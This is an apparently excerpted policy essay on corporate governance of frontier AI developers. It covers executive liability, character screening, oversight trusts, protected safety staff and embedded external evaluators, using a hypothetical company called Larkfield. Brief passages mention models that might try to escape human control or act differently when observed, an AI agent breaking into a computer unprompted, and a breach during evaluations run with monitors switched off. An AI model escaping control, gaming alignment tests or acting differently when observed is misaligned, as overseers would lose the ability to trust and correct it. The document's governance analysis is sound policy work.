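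Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisory team inside each company, with an employee's access and the power to halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The companies would pay into a shared fund so that none could cut off its own supervisor's funding, and the person with the power to halt work would not report to the chief executive. A contract could establish this arrangement without a new law. However, it would be least reliable when it was most needed, because a company that stood to lose years of work from a halt could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and expect legislation to be necessary eventually.

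The two clocks are published figures for how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each. The first review ends six months after its model is ready, the second eight months after and the third ten. By then the company may be using one unchecked model to help build the next. A second team would remove the delay, so a growing delay could just mean that the company has hired too few reviewers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to commit in advance to what it must finish checking before it takes the next step, and they don't treat any particular ratio of the two times as a sign of danger.

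They would start with publication, which one company can do alone. To support this, they collected 50 older mechanisms, from the Roman tribunes' veto to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and labelled each by the question it addresses. Of these, 14 involve an insider who can refuse, 13 an outside check, 10 the pace of decisions and 5 publicity, while 8 cover the whole argument. They found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

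The list of fifty examples is weak support because the paper's authors chose them, and they were unlikely to include a rule that somebody tried and soon dropped. Some entries, such as Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, are not institutions. Another, the 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, needed both governments to agree. The paper describes the list as illustrative, not as evidence, and discloses that three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. A better argument for publishing a decision record is its low cost.

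An independent body of five to seven members would eventually judge what the companies publish. Members would serve fixed three-year terms and could be removed only by a majority of their colleagues. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's funding. The outline leaves open who would choose the first members, which was also one of the main doubts about Anthropic's trust.

### Personal liability

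Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company, argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that AI executives stand to make billions from decisions for which they risk nothing personally. He wants consequences, though not for every failure, for leaders who knowingly release a system that poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

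An executive who is liable only for dangers she knows about has a reason not to look for them. American food and drug law avoids this problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to use it, not that he intended any harm. His fine was $250, but in 2015 a judge relied on the same principle to sentence two egg-company executives to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak.

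Holding executives responsible for rats in a food warehouse works because everyone agrees that a warehouse should have none. Engineers don't agree on how much risk is acceptable in an AI model, so a similar rule for AI might punish executives for failing to meet a standard that nobody had written down.

A narrower approach would punish lying. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to personally certify its accounts. Anyone who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, compares AI companies' safety claims with the accounts that led to that law, because the companies report on their own models and no one is personally liable for misrepresenting them. SB 53 already forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but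 only the company pays the penalty.

A court could check a signed statement about safety tests against the test results more easily than it could decide whether a release was reckless. Even so, in 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but he maintained that they had deceived him.

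### Liability for the company

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, presents a draft bill that state legislatures could adopt. It would make the developer of a frontier model pay for catastrophic harm even if the developer had been careful, as the law already does for companies that use explosives. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to essential services. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside the company, which they usually can't see.

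Under the full bill published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. If it let anyone download the model, it would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the rest.

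Holding the company liable would compensate victims much better than suing an executive, because even a founder with $20 billion could not pay for a large catastrophe. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion estimates that a new model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and that delaying release to fix the problem would cost $2 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the company ought to wait. But its own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, so releasing the model looks profitable. The threat of prison might persuade the chief executive to wait even if the threat of bankruptcy did not. A fine would deter her less, since the company could pay it for her unless the law prohibited that.

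Criminal law could also apply to the company. American courts generally hold a company guilty of crimes its employees commit, but this rule fits badly when an AI agent breaks into a computer and no employee told it to. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from the system. The article recommends a new offence written for AI companies instead.

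Some of the industry wants less liability. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Victims would have to show what executives knew, a burden the Future of Life Institute wants to remove.

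### Regulating the company as a whole

Any rule about AI leaders must define which companies it covers. Under SB 53, coverage depends first on the computing power used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes using characteristics of the company instead, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

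They argue that the computing power used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it used more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, which almost certainly fell below the usual training threshold, still beat many larger models at programming and mathematics. Training is also hard to define. If one model generates practice material for another, officials have to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate it. Different states could reach different answers, and a company could design its training to stay just under the threshold.

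Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might hire a saboteur, let a foreign spy steal a valuable algorithm, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop bad decisions. This part of their argument bears most on vetting, because a chief executive's fitness affects everything the company does. Similarly, bank regulators approve a bank's executives rather than each loan.

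One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Courts already disregard such arrangements in banking and labour law, and with so few frontier developers, a split would be obvious. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

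They list possible duties without endorsing any in particular, from regular disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. An intermediate option would require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied heavily on a memo that one colleague had compiled in secret. A chief risk officer could have given them information openly.

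### Testing for character

In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann consider people with strong tendencies towards psychopathy, narcissism, manipulation and sadism. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Such people tend to want power, and some are good at getting it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had several of these traits.
2. In power, they can do much more harm than an ordinary bad leader.
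3. Advanced AI and other new technologies could make that harm larger or permanent.
4. So it is worth a lot to make their rise even slightly less likely.

Althaus and Baumann recommend research into tests that people cannot manipulate and that could be used to screen heads of government and chief executives. A candidate for chief executive of an AI company would have to take such a test before the board could appoint her.

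The evidence for the first step is mixed. In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and executives whom their companies had picked for development programmes. About 4% of this non-random sample reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1% of the general population. Their colleagues tended to rate high scorers as good communicators and strategic thinkers but poor performers and team members. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders.

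Diagnosing famous people from a distance is also unreliable. In 1964 a magazine asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. Almost 1,200 said he was not, although hardly any could have examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to diagnose public figures they had not examined.

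### How well the tests work

The standard test for psychopathy is a checklist of 20 items, which a trained examiner scores after interviewing the person and searching their records. The records make it harder for the person to deceive the examiner, but the test was designed for prisoners, whose records are much more revealing than an executive's. The score can also depend on which side the examiner is working for. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 experts to assess the same offenders. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores, on average, than those who believed they were working for the defence. If an AI company paid for its chief executive's assessment, the examiner might similarly give a lower score.

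Questionnaires are cheaper but easier to fake. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) combined experiments in which people tried to look good on personality tests, and found that participants could raise their scores by between half and nearly one standard deviation. An average person who improves by a full standard deviation appears to be in the top sixth. Real job applicants seem to exaggerate less than this, but a candidate to run a frontier AI company has more to gain than most of them and can afford a better coach.

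Honesty tests predict some misconduct. A 1993 review by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt put their correlation with job performance at 0.41, which is high for a test of this kind. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) applied stricter standards to the studies and got 0.15, which would explain about 2% of the differences in performance between workers. They found a higher correlation with misconduct, 0.32. Most of these studies concerned ordinary employees and offences such as theft or absence. Nobody has tested whether any questionnaire predicts who will hide a dangerous result from a board, and there are too few frontier AI leaders to find out.

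Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5% of candidates are dangerous, and that a test correctly identifies 80% of dangerous candidates and 80% of safe ones.

| Of 1,000 candidates | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous | 40 | 10 |
| 950 safe | 190 | 760 |
| All | 230 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 candidates who fail, or about 17%, are dangerous. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are far more safe candidates than dangerous ones.

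The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| | Dangerous people among those who fail | Dangerous people among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17% | 1.3% |
| The job attracts more dangerous people (20% of candidates) | 50% | 5.9% |
| Coaching halves the number of dangerous people the test catches | 10% | 3.8% |
| Everyone who fails takes a second, unrelated test of equal quality | 46% | 1.9% |

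The coaching row is the most worrying because the test still rejects 190 safe people, yet those who pass are hardly safer than the original group. The second test helps only if it relies on different evidence, since a person who can charm one interviewer can probably charm another.

A 17% chance of being dangerous might still be enough to reject a candidate. In the original example, rejecting everyone who fails the test keeps out 40 dangerous candidates but loses 190 good ones, or 4.75 good candidates for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if appointing a dangerous person is more than 4.75 times as bad as losing a good one, which is probably true for control of a frontier AI system. Using a failed test to dismiss a sitting chief executive is much harder to justify. She would still have a more than four in five chance of being safe, and whoever runs the test would gain a way to remove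 her.

The United States already requires psychological assessments for some dangerous private-sector jobs. Workers who want unescorted access to a nuclear power plant must pass one, as well as a background check. The president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons, does not have to take one. For ordinary jobs, American disability law restricts medical examinations before a job offer. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that this restriction covered a personality test designed partly to detect mental illness. A law requiring screening at AI companies would therefore need to include an explicit exception to this restriction.

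A regulator may learn more by asking former colleagues about a candidate's conduct than by asking the candidate about her character. It could confidentially ask people who had worked under her whether she punished people for bringing bad news or told different stories to different people. Rivals might lie, so the regulator would have to check the accounts it received and let her respond.

### Security clearances for executives

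The US government already vets executives of defence contractors in a similar way. About 10,000 companies handle its classified information, and a Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, supervises most of them. The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must each hold a security clearance as high as the company's. Other directors may not need a clearance if the board formally excludes them from classified information.

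An applicant for a security clearance answers detailed questions about her past homes and jobs, debts, drug use, arrests and foreign contacts. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her, and officials weigh the results under 13 guidelines. One covers psychological conditions, but most concern conduct that leaves evidence. Automatic checks continue after she gets the clearance. The process is harder to fake than a questionnaire because much of the evidence comes from other people, and lying on the form is a crime.

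Contractors' employees also have a right to a hearing because of a lawsuit by William Greene, a vice president of an engineering company. The government withdrew his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations, and he lost his job. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised a process in which he could not question his accusers. Employees can now put their case to an administrative judge, though the courts rarely overrule the final decision.

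Politics has sometimes influenced these procedures. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government did not annul that decision until 2022, long after his death. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had called the 2020 election secure while heading the government's cybersecurity agency. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs had become an executive. Krebs resigned from the company within days.

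A person can control a company without being cleared for all of its work. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Elon Musk lacked access to some of SpaceX's most secret government work, although he controlled the company. The clearance guidelines are about whether a person can keep secrets and resist foreign pressure, so a patriotic, solvent and discreet executive could pass every check and still release a dangerous model to beat a competitor.

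### Directors whom the owner does not choose

If a foreign company buys an American defence contractor, officials may fear that the new owner will demand secrets. They can ask the owner to sign a proxy agreement that transfers most of its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. The government must approve these proxy holders, who can have no earlier ties to the owner or the contractor. They run the contractor as its directors, and the owner can remove them only for serious misconduct or neglect, and only with the government's consent.

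The owner keeps the profits and a say in a few basic matters, such as a merger or the sale of the whole business. When the secrets are less sensitive, the owner can keep some board seats as long as approved outsiders outnumber its representatives. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, works this way.

Proxy agreements show that a profitable company can operate for years under directors whom its owner did not freely choose. A fitness test does not settle what to do when an unsuitable person already owns the company. Under a proxy agreement, that owner can keep the investment even if they remain untrustworthy.

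Owners accept these terms because they want defence contracts, so an AI company that didn't need such contracts could refuse. The government would also be vetting the leaders of a company it buys from. If the Pentagon had had the power to approve Anthropic's directors during their dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, it could have withheld approval from anyone who disagreed with it.

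## Applying these rules to an AI company

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield has a chief executive, a seven-member board and a five-seat oversight trust. The trust elects four of the directors, much as Anthropic's does, and can also halt a training run or a release. Larkfield's founders want rules that will still work after they retire, so they borrow rules from central banks, courts and bank regulators. Those rules worked under particular conditions, only some of which hold at an AI company.

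| Rule | Condition that made it work elsewhere | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence with a mandate | Anyone could check the result against an official figure | No |
| Long, staggered terms | Experience kept its value for a decade or more | In part |
| Removal only for cause | A court could judge the grounds | Yes, if the trust's rules list them |
| Vetting before appointment | The regulator understood the job | For honesty, but hardly for competence |
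| Power to remove a chief executive | The company could not afford to defy the overseer | Not yet |

### A mandate that outsiders can check

A central banker may want surprise inflation because it briefly raises output. Larkfield's executives have a similar reason to release a model too soon, since an early launch briefly puts them ahead of their rivals. But nobody publishes a measure of safety comparable to the inflation rate, which a statistics office publishes every month.

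Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She helped investigate the Hugging Face breach for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers most of the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. The risk of escape is harder to measure than inflation, partly because a model, unlike a price, may behave differently when it is observed.

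Larkfield could instead write a mandate about conduct:

- Automated monitors run during every test of an unreleased model.
- A named manager answers each serious written warning within ten working days.
- No model goes on sale until an outside team has finished reviewing it.

An auditor could check all of these. The rule about monitors would have exposed a failure at OpenAI, where the monitors were off during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. But Larkfield could obey every rule and still release a dangerous model if nobody thought to test for the danger.

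Trustees with such an incomplete mandate should have less power than central bankers. Larkfield's trustees can delay or stop a model, but they can't order a release or choose the model's values. If they are too cautious, the company loses money and its customers wait for a useful product. These are real harms, but people can usually recover from them.

### How long trustees should serve

Larkfield's founders first consider ten-year terms, with one seat opening every two years. Someone who newly gained the right to appoint trustees would fill the first seat within two years and the next two at two-year intervals. Three seats make a majority, so appointing a majority would take four to six years. With five-year terms, a seat opens every year and the wait falls to two to three years.

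| Terms | Wait for a new majority | Longest a poor trustee can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, staggered | 4 to 6 years | 10 years |
| Five years, staggered | 2 to 3 years | 5 years |
| One year, all ending together | At most 1 year | 1 year, unless reappointed |

If the US president appointed the trustees, ten-year terms, unlike five-year terms, would stop a president from choosing a majority through scheduled vacancies in a single four-year presidency. Ten-year terms would also delay a better president who wanted to replace a bad majority, including one the founders had chosen.

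These figures hold only if trustees finish their terms. At Anthropic, five trustees left in just over three years, and at that rate three of Larkfield's seats would open in about two years even if the terms lasted ten. Larkfield therefore needs to give trustees reasons to stay, such as a full salary and a two-year ban on working for any AI developer if they leave early. Those who finish their terms could join other developers, as Federal Reserve governors who complete theirs may join a bank. The ban on working for Larkfield itself would apply to all trustees, because they could otherwise hope for a job from the people they supervise.

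Long terms suit work that changes slowly. A judge who learned contract law nine years ago can still use most of it. A trustee who began a ten-year term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would serve until 2032, although the people who appointed her were thinking of a chatbot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If the doubled pace lasted, a ten-year term would cover about twenty years of progress at the earlier rate.

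A trustee's technical knowledge goes out of date faster than some of her other skills, such as noticing when a manager has avoided a question, but staff can supply newer technical knowledge. Five-year staggered terms seem a reasonable compromise, and making them non-renewable means trustees don't have to please whoever would decide on their reappointment.

The other trustees need a way to remove a colleague who hides a conflict of interest or stops attending meetings. Delaware's Court of Chancery could decide whether the trustees had proved one of the listed grounds. The court specialises in company and trust disputes and can hear urgent cases within weeks. It could not remove an honest, hard-working trustee with poor judgement. She would keep her vote for up to five years, so the others would have to outvote her.

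### Who should appoint them

Staggered terms slow down whoever appoints the trustees, but they don't improve the choices. Incumbents who choose their successors, as in Anthropic's trust, tend to pick people like themselves, and shareholders would favour profit. A government answers to voters, but after the Commerce Department's secret order in June 2026, a company could reasonably fear trustees picked by the president.

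A mixed commission, like the one that selects judges in England and Wales, spreads the choice among several groups. Suppose each possible appointer has a 20% chance of filling every seat it controls with unsuitable people. If a single appointer fills all five of Larkfield's seats, the trust has a 20% chance of an unsuitable majority. If five independent appointers fill one seat each, the chance falls to about 6%. But the chance of at least one unsuitable trustee rises from 20% to 67%, which matters if one person can leak secrets or obstruct the others. The appointers would probably also make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

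Choosing citizens by lot makes the appointers hard to influence beforehand, because nobody knows who they will be. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many countries still choose juries by lot. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens studied their country's abortion law and recommended relaxing it, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A citizens' panel might also be more patient than shareholders with a delayed product. In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

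Most citizens could not judge a safety test, though, so Larkfield would have them choose the trustees rather than serve as trustees. A commission whose members come from a science academy, a lawyers' association and the existing trust would propose three qualified people for each vacancy. Twenty-five citizens chosen by lot would interview the three and pick one. The company could object once, in writing. A persuasive candidate might still charm the panel, but only after convincing the commission that she was qualified. Larkfield's executives could pack the shortlist only by influencing several organisations they don't run.

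### What a regulator could check

Bank regulators can judge a candidate's competence because they have watched thousands of executives succeed or fail, but no AI regulator has that experience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could run safety assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

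The small number of companies would also make it easy to vet people. If five companies each had seven directors, including the chief executive, and five trustees, the regulator would cover 60 people. If those people stayed five years on average, twelve new ones would need vetting each year. Officials could spend weeks on each, whereas British bank regulators interview only about one candidate in twenty. But officials would learn more slowly, because twelve appointments a year might produce only one clear failure in several years.

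For now, vetting would work best on honesty, debts, outside investments and how candidates have treated colleagues who brought bad news. Competence is easier to assess for Larkfield's trust as a whole, as the European Central Bank does for bank boards. The regulator could check that at least one trustee has done technical AI research and another has run an organisation in a crisis.

### Surviving a revolt

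The Bank of England needed only to speak to Barclays to get its chief executive removed in 2012, because banks need their regulator's goodwill. Larkfield's trust has no such power over the company. If its directors dismissed the chief executive, they might face a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Or they might face pressure from investors and the president, as Nvidia's board did in November 2026 before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

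To prepare for a dismissal, the trust could ask the directors each year to agree on a deputy willing to run the company the next morning. Before dismissing anyone, the directors could ask lawyers to summarize the evidence for the staff, leaving out confidential details. They could also try to protect employees' money by promising that any planned share sale would go ahead, though they couldn't force outside buyers to take part. They also couldn't prevent a mass departure, because California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, and companies that agree not to hire each other's staff may break antitrust law.

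The trust would have a better chance with a smaller intervention. A thirty-day halt leaves the chief executive in place, so employees have less reason to quit, and the trust can lift the halt if the concern proves mistaken. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two delays without provoking a revolt. A trust that could only change the board might put up with several bad decisions before risking a fight.

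Someone also has to carry out the halt on the servers, which may not happen if every engineer with access to them reports to the chief executive. Larkfield could require two electronic approvals to launch a model, one from the product team and one from a head of safety whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Safety staff who report past the chief executive

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Caputo (2024) argued for that kind of protection, using OpenAI in 2024 as his example. The chief executive appointed the internal Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and the company's policy didn't protect the group's members from removal. Because the group decided which concerns to pass on to the board, the board relied on people the chief executive had chosen for the information it needed to overrule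 him.

The group's membership also changed every year, which left little time to gain experience. Caputo proposed that safety staff report directly to the board, which would approve their appointments, and that they be protected from removal. A separate fund would pay for their work, so that they could oppose a profitable launch without risking their jobs.

He took the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission as his models. The Supreme Court has since ended the trade commissioners' protection from dismissal, but its ruling doesn't apply to private companies, so Larkfield can still promise its head of safety similar protection. An ordinary employment contract would be a weak promise, because courts usually award a dismissed manager money rather than order the company to take them back. Larkfield's charter could instead say that the head of safety can't be dismissed without the trust's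 agreement.

Caputo accepts that his plan would create friction and use money that could have gone into better products. It might also make engineers guarded around a colleague who reports over their manager's head. A protected head of safety could be lazy or wrong, which is a reason to give her a fixed term. The plan also depends on the people who receive her reports. At OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, a warning sent past the chief executive might reach people who had already approved his plans. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

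### Evaluators inside the companies

Larkfield's trustees also need information from people who don't work for the company. Outside testers used to see little more than the nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because companies use new models internally long before they sell them. Testing that late could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development.

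In September 2026 Amodei and then Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six people from METR equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

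METR's work at Anthropic was small relative to the company's size. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment.

Access to the private version still made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible. After reading that version, METR concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's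 Risk Report*, METR, 2026).

The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might be dangerous, but it means outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

OpenAI's terms are narrower in several ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms and concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

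| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the October assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, though not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
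| What the evaluators can reveal about these limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not cleared in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before any serious conversation, so an engineer with a complaint about her manager would probably stay quiet. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, that evaluators could ask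 to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

The rules have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed contract terms that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto an earlier METR review altogether but did not remove anything.

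Larkfield's trustees are not competitors, so the company has little reason to hide the evidence from them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and Larkfield could have every evaluator do the same for its trustees. The trust, rather than the company, would hire the evaluators and decide what they could see. The trust would also need perhaps twenty permanent staff who could read internal messages and talk to anyone. At $1 million each, they would cost $20 million a year, about 0.03% of what Anthropic has committed to spend over the next year.

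### People without conflicts

Some critics doubt that enough independent people exist. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

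METR is funded by donations and publishes its conflicts of interest, which addresses part of the problem. If the trust hired the evaluators, they also wouldn't need the company's permission to continue their work. Friendships are harder to address, because the people who know how to test frontier models have mostly worked alongside the people who build them. Larkfield could use two evaluation teams with different backgrounds and compare their findings, though this would require more specialists, who are scarce.

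Trustees should be easier to find. If five companies had trusts like Larkfield's and every trustee served a full term, the trusts would need five new trustees a year in total, or about eight if trustees left as often as they have at Anthropic. Retired judges, central bankers and scientists could do much of the work if they had a good technical staff.

### Owners, relocation and rivals

Owners who bought their shares after the trust was created have a weak argument that the right to choose managers was part of what they bought. For example, people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 knew that they could not choose most of its directors.

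It is much stronger against a law that forced a trust on Meta. Owners have no right to endanger other people, but that principle more clearly justifies safety rules than a change in who elects the board. Since 1976, German law has taken part of that choice from owners by having employees elect half of the supervisory board at most companies with more than 2,000 workers. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1979, partly because the shareholders' side could still break a tie. Larkfield's trust elects four of seven directors, so a law copying it would go further than the one the court approved.

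A company might also leave a jurisdiction to avoid its rules. A rule that depends on where a company is incorporated is easy to escape, as SpaceX showed when it moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas without moving its rocket operations. A rule that depends on where a company sells its models or runs its data centres is harder to avoid. If compliance costs Larkfield 3% of its revenue, it might abandon a state that provides 2% of its sales, but not a country that provides half. It could still train a model abroad and use it only internally, where a rule about sales would not apply. Larkfield's charter could require the trust's consent before the company moved a model overseas, but a company without such a trust could move one freely.

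Competition is the most serious objection. Suppose Larkfield and a rival each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the total risk is about 4%. If the trust makes Larkfield slow down and this halves its risk, the total falls to about 3%. But if the rival then rushes to take Larkfield's customers and its own risk rises to 3%, the total returns to about 4%. The trust is still worthwhile if rivals react less than this, or if they copy its methods, but nobody has a good estimate of how they would react.

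Cotra therefore wants shared technical standards that apply to every developer, including those in other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, but Austin points out that FINRA works because a federal agency supervises it, and the AI companies' body has no such supervisor. The body could do little about a developer that refused to join.
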